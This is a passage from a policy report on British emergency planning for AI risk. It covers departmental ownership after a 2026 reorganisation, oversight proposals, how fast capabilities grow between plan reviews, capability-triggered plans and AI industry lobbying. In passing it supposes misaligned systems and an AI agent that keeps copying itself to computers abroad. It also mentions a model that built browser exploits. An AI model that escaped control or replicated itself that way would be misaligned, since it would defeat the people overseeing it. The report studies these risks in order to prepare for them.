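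A single owner is therefore not enough. Responsibilities overlapped, so each body could easily assume that another was doing the work, and nobody outside the Department of Health was responsible for checking that it was done. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) includes research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of Cambridge, who found no set process or oversight mechanism for ensuring that departments' risk plans were adequate.

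Ministers have nevertheless kept the model. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the government would strengthen lead departments rather than create a new body. Most recently, the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) set a common baseline for national resilience. Auditors can use it to check plans, but somebody still has to carry out the checks. Overlap also remains a problem. The National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected to the others.

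### Who holds AI risk in the UK

Until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the obvious owner of AI risk. It housed the AI Security Institute and kept the government's AI risk register. Andy Burnham then became prime minister and broke the department up. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and creates an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet at the centre. By December, responsibilities looked roughly like this:

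| Body | Its part in AI risk |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, with the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | AI strategy, the national risk register, coordination in an emergency |
| AI Security Institute, now under the Cabinet Office | Testing frontier models, research on loss of control, advice to ministers |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Carrying out the AI strategy, mainly for growth and public services |
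| AI cabinet committee, announced in November | Decisions that involve several departments |
| National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Advice on cyber defence, help during serious attacks |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety, telecoms and, apparently, the government's own cybersecurity |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation policy; shares the AI minister with the Cabinet Office |
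| Departments that own acute risks | Power cuts, outbreaks and attacks that AI might cause or worsen |

The entry for the government's own cybersecurity is uncertain because responsibility for it has moved so often. As prime minister, Starmer transferred it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT to integrate it into the Government Digital Service (*Machinery of Government*, 2025). Thirteen months later, Burnham moved that service to the culture department. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, however, he told the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, to commission a review of every department's cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

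It is less clear who is now responsible for the AI risk register. The register and the team that kept it, the Central AI Risk Function, presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with AI strategy, but the fact sheet mentions neither, so a council planner could not use it to confirm the move. The AI Security Institute's website still described the institute as part of the abolished department when it published a letter to Burnham on 30 November.

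Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, considers the break-up a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argues that one department could look at AI as a whole, alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of its own creation. She warns of confusion unless Burnham demands clearer responsibilities. There were early signs of it. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, a Commons committee was still asking three secretaries of state where the department's teams would go.

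The new arrangement's one clear advantage is access to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. The institute's directors wrote directly to Burnham on 29 November, and he announced the cabinet committee the next day. Dunlop concedes that DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments.

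The Taskforce is less reassuring as a risk owner. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth. It reports to the Cabinet Secretary and to Narayan, the minister who leads it, while its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports to Burnham. The Cabinet Office compares it to the Vaccine Taskforce, but that body had a product to deliver, whereas success against loss of control would mean that nothing happened. The government did add some safety expertise in September by also making Jade Leung the Taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

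None of this settles who would prepare the country for a loss of control. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated that work across government. In reply, Narayan cited the institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on AI systems that reliably follow human goals. Both might make an emergency less likely, but he named no coordinating body or plan.

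The Cabinet Office is now the department most likely to be made responsible for the risk from AI. Hallett wanted it to take over preparation for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and the July changes come close to doing that for AI, apparently by accident. But the Cabinet Office is also supposed to coordinate and challenge lead departments, so if it leads on AI it will have to challenge its own work.

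The European Union has a clearer arrangement for dealing with the companies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises makers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones that offer their models in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require its withdrawal from the market. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. But national governments still do most emergency planning, so the officials who know most about the models do not write the plans for hospitals and power grids.

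### Proposals for stronger oversight

Ord's 2021 paper has the most detailed proposal. He borrowed the "three lines of defence" from the private sector, where one group manages a risk, another oversees that group, and a third audits both. Small units of two to six officials would manage extreme risks inside departments, including one for AI. A chief risk officer would assign each risk to a minister and judge whether the plans were good enough. An independent institute with a staff of 13 would audit the system and advise the chief risk officer. Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, about half to run the three lines and half for the first improvements.

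This proposal fits the pandemic record well. A chief risk officer with those powers could have found the unassigned actions from Exercise Alice and made someone responsible for them. The proposal was also cheap. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's earlier evidence to the House of Lords, costed the AI unit at £260,000 a year for three officials. The government has since committed far more money to managing AI risk directly. The November Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Independent oversight of that work has not grown in the same way.

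There are reasons to doubt that Ord's proposal would work. He placed the AI unit in the business department, which the government abolished in 2023, and a second department responsible for AI policy has since closed. Banks also used three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, and a parliamentary commission on banking standards later concluded that the system had given them a false sense of security. Ord recognises that the chief risk officer would need seniority and strong political support, but creating the post would not by itself provide either.

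A Lords committee on risk planning took up part of the idea in 2021. According to wired-gov, the committee wanted a chief risk officer to head a new office that would set standards and audit preparedness. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness later complained that the post still did not exist. The witness wanted somebody outside the department to oversee each risk owner, and independent experts accountable to Parliament to scrutinise both. That would be stricter than Ord's version, in which the auditors send their recommendations to the chief risk officer.

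Hallett proposed an independent statutory body to advise ministers and assess how well prepared the country was, which would put the scrutiny outside government. Had it existed before 2020, it could have reported publicly that the pandemic strategy was years out of date. Because it would be established by law, a prime minister could not abolish it in a week by reorganising government. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer asked whether the government had considered something like the Climate Change Committee, the statutory adviser on cutting emissions.

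The weakness of such a body is that ministers can ignore its advice. A body for AI would also need access to secret and commercial information, and staff who understand frontier models. The AI Security Institute has much of that expertise but works for the government it would be judging. It published its November letter at Burnham's request, and a future prime minister might prefer to keep a similar letter private.

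In November 2026 the National Resilience Committee asked for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the top rank of the civil service. It also wanted the prime minister to make an annual statement to Parliament. Parliament would then have one person to question about emergencies that involve several departments, and ministers would find it harder to neglect the subject.

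Putting someone senior in charge did not solve the problem before COVID-19, though. Theresa May took pandemic influenza seriously as prime minister, but her ministerial committee's requests still came to nothing. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) quotes Oliver Letwin, a former minister for national resilience, as having seen short-term politics and "the dynamics of Whitehall" block serious efforts. He wanted a resilience law modelled on the Climate Change Act. Ministers also change jobs quickly. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* notes that all eight Cabinet Office ministers changed in July 2026. A senior official who stayed through such changes might matter more than the minister.

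Ministerial committees have often not lasted, which is a reason for caution about Burnham's. After May's committee stopped meeting, the 2021 Lords committee asked the UK government to bring it back, and the government replied that it had set up a new one. In January 2023 a minister again announced a resilience sub-committee.

These proposals are compatible. For AI, the statutory body would probably add the most, because the Cabinet Office cannot credibly audit its own work. Before setting up that body, the government could publicly name who is responsible for the risk of losing control of AI. This would cost almost nothing, and an auditor would then know whose plan to ask for.

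### When a company controls the hazard

A company can delay a model, add safeguards or switch it off, so governments can try to prevent an AI emergency at its source, by persuasion or by law.

Britain already plans for hazards that private companies control, so private control does not in itself prevent preparation. The operator of a large chemical plant must show regulators how it will prevent a major accident, and must give the local council the information it needs to plan for an emergency outside the site. But inspectors can visit a chemical plant because it is in Britain, while companies do most of their work on frontier models abroad. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute, but companies could decline both.

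The government also depends on the companies for much of what it knows. The AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". But in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which preceded Burnham's warning, the evidence on how far AI now builds AI came largely from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, Anthropic reported that AI models led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day. The testing organisation METR estimated that models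 were improving about twice as fast as a result, but this outside estimate also relied on internal data.

These figures may well be accurate, but a company could overstate them to impress investors or understate them to avoid regulation, and officials would struggle to tell. Governments also relied on others for early news of COVID-19, but once the virus reached a country, that country's laboratories could study it. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the company allows it or a law requires it.

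A company can also give up or lose control of a model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the company cannot recall it. Theft would have much the same effect. No single party would then control the hazard, as with a virus, and the government would have to rely on whatever it had prepared. Even while the company keeps control, an emergency plan has to cover who there can shut a model down, how officials would reach that person at night, and what they would do if the person refused.

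## Keeping plans up to date with a fast-changing hazard

An emergency plan can go out of date even if somebody competent is clearly responsible for it. A list of night-time contacts at AI companies, for example, may be wrong if nobody has revised it recently. Officials need to revise a plan more often when the hazard changes faster, and the speed of change is one of the largest differences between AI and pandemics.

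### Two kinds of speed

A hazard can be fast because an emergency unfolds quickly once it starts, which means more has to be ready beforehand. The hazard itself can also change a lot between reviews of the plan, and existing preparations may then no longer suit it.

Pandemics spread quickly, but the hazard they pose changes slowly. The British strategy of 2011 planned for a wave of deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. Respiratory viruses passed between people in 2020 much as they had in 1918, and the changes that helped them travel faster, such as mass air travel, took decades. The strategy was still in force in 2020, but its main fault was planning only for influenza, which was already a mistake in 2011.

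An AI emergency may unfold quickly, and AI itself may change quickly. The testing organisation METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An attacker can also run many copies at once. But nobody has seen a large AI emergency, so its pace is a guess. The evidence on how fast AI itself is changing is much better.

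### How far AI moves between reviews

In his *Foreword* to the 2023 edition of the UK's register, Dowden pointed out that three years had passed since the 2020 edition. New editions followed in 2025 and 2026. But the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers AI in more detail, dates from July 2025, and its next edition may not appear until 2029.

In the month the government published that analysis, the best AI model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro, released that October, scored 13%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% the following March, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, fourteen months after the 5% score, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the test saturated, meaning that it could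 no longer show improvement. Epoch AI had cut Tier 4 from 48 problems to 43 in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, but removing five unsolved problems would have raised a score of 38% only to about 42%.

Scores on a single benchmark can rise quickly because developers concentrate on it, so a broader measure is more informative. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Extending the newer trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164–174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of that range, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that month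 in *The Epoch Brief*. Progress may therefore have sped up again, though one model is not enough to show it.

The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Globaia explains that Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. At 14 points a year, an eighteen-month gap between registers corresponds to 21 points, slightly more than the 20-point difference between those two models.

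### A worked example

To calculate how far a plan has fallen behind, a planner needs a measure that, unlike the index, can double. One such measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that an AI agent completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR figures showing that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

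If a capability doubles every *d* months and officials review the plan every *T* months, the capability grows between reviews by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If capability doubles every six months and a plan is reviewed every two years, capability grows by a factor of 2^(24/6), or 16, between reviews. If danger rises in proportion to capability, the hazard by the next review is 16 times larger than the one the plan was written for.

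| Doubling time | Review every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 days | 7 times | 51 times | 360 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

Two of these doubling times come from METR's data. METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% range of 104–158 days. Over two years, that seemingly narrow range allows anything from a 25-fold to a 130-fold increase, so a planner can be confident that the capability will grow a great deal without knowing even roughly how much.

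Danger may well not rise in proportion. If breaking into a water company's control system takes an expert ten hours, doubling the time horizon from one hour to two would hardly matter, but doubling it from eight hours to sixteen might matter a great deal. Danger also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has, and whether defenders are using similar models to find weaknesses first.

The time horizon is also easy to misread as a measure of how long an AI agent can work unsupervised. METR uses mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, and finds that agents do worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee.

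This is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, because an attacker can try again after a failure, while an employer can't accept an employee who fails half the time. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

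### Revising the register continuously

The most obvious remedy is to review the plan more often. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report on British emergency planning, says officials already update the secret National Security Risk Assessment on a rolling basis.

Rolling updates help only if a risk already has an entry, and AI has no entry as an acute risk. They can also become a series of small corrections that leave the main assumption unchanged, like the "refresh" that health officials planned for the influenza strategy. Changing the method takes longer. The Cabinet Office is considering whether to assess several scenarios for each risk, which would suit AI well, but it will not apply the results of its review until 2027.

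The register's five-year period is also a problem, because a capability that doubles every six months would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and a single likelihood would cover very different hazards. Officials could give AI risks a separate likelihood for each of the next two years and leave later years unscored.

More frequent revision also has a cost. A hospital can't retrain its staff every six months because a department has changed a scenario.

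### Tying plans to capabilities instead of dates

A government could also decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a particular capability. For example, once any model can break into a typical water company's systems without help, the department responsible might have eight weeks to check that every company can run its pumps by hand. This way, the work starts sooner if progress speeds up, and nobody wastes money on early preparations if it stalls.

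AI companies have discussed similar triggers for their own development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common capability limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in the main measure.

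An emergency planner can use the most advanced models as an early warning. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best freely downloadable model trails the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. When a closed model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can still restrict who uses it. If the gap doesn't shrink, planners then have about half a year before criminals can run a comparable model on their own computers. That is enough time to warn companies and rehearse a response, but not to train people for a new profession or pass a complicated law.

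All this depends on good measurements, which are hard to get. Some tests can no longer reliably measure further progress. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A plan that relied on either measure to detect further progress would miss it. Other measurements are late or missing, because a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR has skipped several prominent models.

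Companies also have unreleased models. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noticed that Kaplan's article mentions an internal Anthropic model scoring 186.3 on the company's own version of the capabilities index. The best public model scored 179.4. A government that measured only released models would detect the new model's capabilities late, by however long the company waited to release it.

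The measure may also miss the capability that matters. The proposal Kaplan discusses relies partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Much of the progress since 2024 came from that stage, so a limit based on loss alone could allow a large rise in capability. A combined index can hide differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra led the overall index on release but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. The software engineering score is probably closer to what a cyber planner needs to know.

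Even when a threshold is sensible, people may disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI plausibly the cause. In November 2026 the company said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already met it. She works at METR, which had just assessed Anthropic's pace, but she took no part in the assessment.

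Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5–2.8. These figures don't settle the argument, and outsiders can't easily check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping competitors.

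Planners can reduce these problems by using several measures, setting thresholds well below the top of each scale, and letting someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, which would help if the evaluators could report to governments. A fixed review date is still a useful fallback in case every measure fails.

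### Building capacity that lasts

Some planners would object that it is too early to write detailed AI plans. A plan written in 2023 around chatbots would have been of little use against AI agents three years later. For this reason, the Government Office for Science avoids describing particular models in its scenarios.

The objection applies to detailed instructions, but much of preparation consists of other things. An official who has rehearsed with power companies, the legal authority to order a data centre to disconnect a system, and a reliable way to reach the people who run it would still be useful after several generations of models. South Korea's and Taiwan's testing capacity similarly remained useful from one coronavirus to the next.

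The UK already invests in this kind of capacity. It takes an "all hazards" approach. In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed 23 response capabilities against the worst cases it plans for, with a dedicated team to challenge the results.

General capacity also goes out of date, but more slowly. Masks in the American stockpile rotted, and when Burnham abolished the science department in July 2026, any emergency plan that listed its officials needed new names. Laws go out of date too, and the British government is preparing to review the 2004 Civil Contingencies Act, the framework for its emergency response.

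A more serious danger is that officials assume general capacity will cover everything, as they did with "ready for flu, ready for anything". They can guard against this by testing that capacity on a specific scenario it might not handle, such as an AI agent that keeps copying itself to computers abroad.

### Repeating the scenario work

Regular scenario work can supply such tests. In 2023, the Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025. In June 2026, it replaced them with five new ones, ranging from a slowdown to a "Take-Off" in which misaligned systems pose severe risks.

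In the revision, officials barely changed the main uncertainties, such as how capable AI will become and whether it will remain controllable, but they entirely rewrote the supporting evidence. This suggests that planners can keep a scenario's structure for several years while replacing its details often.

Scenarios have their own weaknesses. The first set was about two years old when the public saw it. The new scenarios have no likelihoods attached. Officials also made them broad enough for every policy area, so each department has to work out what they would mean for its own services before it can prepare.

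### Whether AI allows more time than a virus

AI develops over years and people can slow it down, whereas a new virus arrives with a few weeks' notice and cannot be postponed. Shah was relying on this advantage when he argued that even slow institutions might act in time. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on choices by developers and governments. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI improving itself.

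If a slowdown made a capability double every twelve months instead of every six, the capability would grow fourfold instead of sixteenfold between reviews held every two years. Without a slowdown, reviewing the plan every year would also limit growth between reviews to fourfold. But only the slowdown would give officials more time to train people and pass laws.

Without a slowdown, the time available may shrink. METR thinks that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, perhaps 80%, comes from AI doing AI research, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive, as she says, because progress could meet unforeseen obstacles, and METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes models from all developers. Still,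 planners who assume that AI will take decades to become dangerous now need to justify that assumption.

Comparing the years AI takes to develop with the weeks a virus takes to spread also confuses the time available to prepare with the speed of an emergency once it starts. The weeks begin only when an outbreak does, and governments had years to prepare before COVID-19 too. Slowing the development of new models would give governments more time to prepare, but it would not slow an attack by an AI agent that was already running.

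## Weighing commercial and national interests against action

A slowdown in AI development would cost companies and investors a lot of money, and some governments fear it would help their rivals. Few people had comparable reasons to oppose pandemic preparation before 2020, so the pandemic record may make the outlook for AI seem better than it is.

### Who gained from weak pandemic plans

Almost nobody profited from a bad pandemic plan. When masks rotted in the American stockpile, the loss was spread thinly across millions of people, and no industry had wanted it. Makers of vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective equipment stood to gain from better plans. Critics even accused drug companies of exaggerating the danger of swine influenza in 2009.

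Efforts to prevent a pandemic by limiting activities that might start one did sometimes meet organised opposition. After the SARS outbreak, China banned the sale of civets and other wild animals in 2003, but lifted much of the ban within months. Many farmers and traders depended on the business. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Some virologists protested that the work helped with surveillance and vaccines, and the government allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review process. Neither the traders nor the virologists objected to preparations such as testing laboratories or spare masks.

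Pressure on public budgets affected preparedness. In his foreword to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the minister Pat McFadden blamed "years of underinvestment in public services" for worsening the impact of COVID-19. He had a motive to say so, since the opposing party had led the government for the decade before the pandemic. But spare hospital beds do look like waste in any year without an emergency. Special interests could also distort spending. A maker of anthrax vaccine won a large share of the American stockpile's budget through lobbying, which left less for masks.

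Neglect therefore explains most of the poor preparedness, while opposition explains some of the failure to prevent outbreaks. The same is probably true of AI. A company loses little if a council rehearses for an AI emergency, and may even sell the council cyber defences, but it could lose a lot if a government can delay its next model.

### What the companies stand to lose

Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter limits on political money. The American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, has already passed $100 billion in 2026.

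AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the US midterm elections of November 2026. That is a large sum in politics, but a rule that reduced the value of OpenAI and Anthropic by 1% would cost their shareholders nearly $20 billion, about a hundred times as much.

In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, British officials warn that a few dominant technology firms could also threaten to relocate unless governments gave them low taxes and less regulation. Among the remedies for this dominance, the officials list an ambition for Britain to have its first trillion-dollar technology business by 2035. That ambition gives the government its own reason to avoid upsetting the industry.

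### Lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) calculates from federal disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, though not all of it on AI.

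In Brussels, the digital sector spends €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* counts only large technology companies, which spent more than the banks (€66.7 million) or the energy industry (€52 million).

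Most of the American election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and advocates stronger safeguards.

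*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal election records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. By the end of the elections, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest sum they spent in a general election race was $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

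However, lost races are a poor measure of influence. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money spent in a safe seat can win the goodwill of someone who will be in Congress anyway. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend more than $8.1 million against Bores might also decide not to write an AI bill, and that wouldn't show up in election results.

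### Blocking rules and shaping them

Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation, although the head of one AI safety group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group tied to the Public First network, according to Earle (2026) in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. When it announced the first half of that sum, Anthropic said that the group opposed federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). According to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both networks accept some safeguards and differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

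In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September went further, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would still override state laws. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)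 judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs before the elections.

A bill that overrides state laws can block rules or shape them, depending on what replaces those laws. Companies that want one strong national standard and companies that want no standard can both support the override, so their support for it is little evidence of their aims.

Governments also try to block rules. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, criticised AI money in his campaign, and won his state senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

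The EU postponed part of its AI Act after passing it. The act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. A new regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to July, delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The official reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies needed technical standards first. That is reasonable, since a company can't easily comply with a requirement that nobody has spelled out.

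The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see the industry's influence instead. Their *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the European Commission's proposals with technology lobbyists' positions. A match suggests influence, but officials might have reached the same view without the lobbying. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the regulation left the provisions for general-purpose models in place. Those provisions matter most for loss of control, so the delay weakened the law less on that danger than on everyday harms.

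In October 2026 the British government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said British law still lacked, among other things, access to models and a power to stop dangerous activity. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026). This fits the account in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) of a government that could not agree how far rules should go.

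Reynolds's worry resembles the one about relocation, except that the companies would withhold a product instead of moving an office. That prospect can deter the government from regulating even if no company makes the threat. The EU is some evidence against him, since it regulates foreign makers of general-purpose models and the leading makers still sell there. Britain is a smaller market, though, and would be easier to leave out.

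### Competition between states

President Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that controlling the pace of American research would give China a significant advantage. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, also reports that the White House had told G20 countries to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Andy Burnham has offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests, but that role is hard to reconcile with Britain's dependence on American models.

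Pandemics produced a milder version of this problem. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists, so it has a reason to report late. But a British laboratory that can test for a new virus does not put Britain at a disadvantage to China, so rivalry gave governments little reason to neglect their own preparations.

Rivalry with China gives governments little reason to neglect AI emergency plans, because a rehearsal in a British hospital does not slow an American company. The argument that China would catch up applies only to limits on development, and its force depends on how close the race is. Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period". If so, it could give up some of that lead to work on safety and still be ahead. If the lead is small, slowing down is riskier unless China does too, and an agreement would have to let each side verify that the other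 was complying.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Some of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 175 million views within weeks. Evan Hubinger, who still works at the company as a scientist, agreed with him and put the risk above 10%.

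One reading is that the warnings are sincere, because people rarely invent claims that damage their own interests. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Hubinger's estimate could frighten customers and encourage regulators while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. Tobacco companies, by contrast, did not let their scientists make statements that could hurt the business.

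The opposite reading is that such warnings are good for business. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which can attract buyers, and rules can keep smaller competitors out. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors", and some members of Congress suspect the same. Anthropic's lobbying partly fits this account. It covered export controls as well as safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and export controls hold back Chinese rivals.

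The second reading explains company campaigns better than resignations, since Coxon no longer gains when Anthropic wins a customer. How well it explains a campaign also depends on the rule in question. The audits in the House draft would apply to four leading developers but not to their smaller rivals, so one of those four could hardly support them to keep newcomers out.

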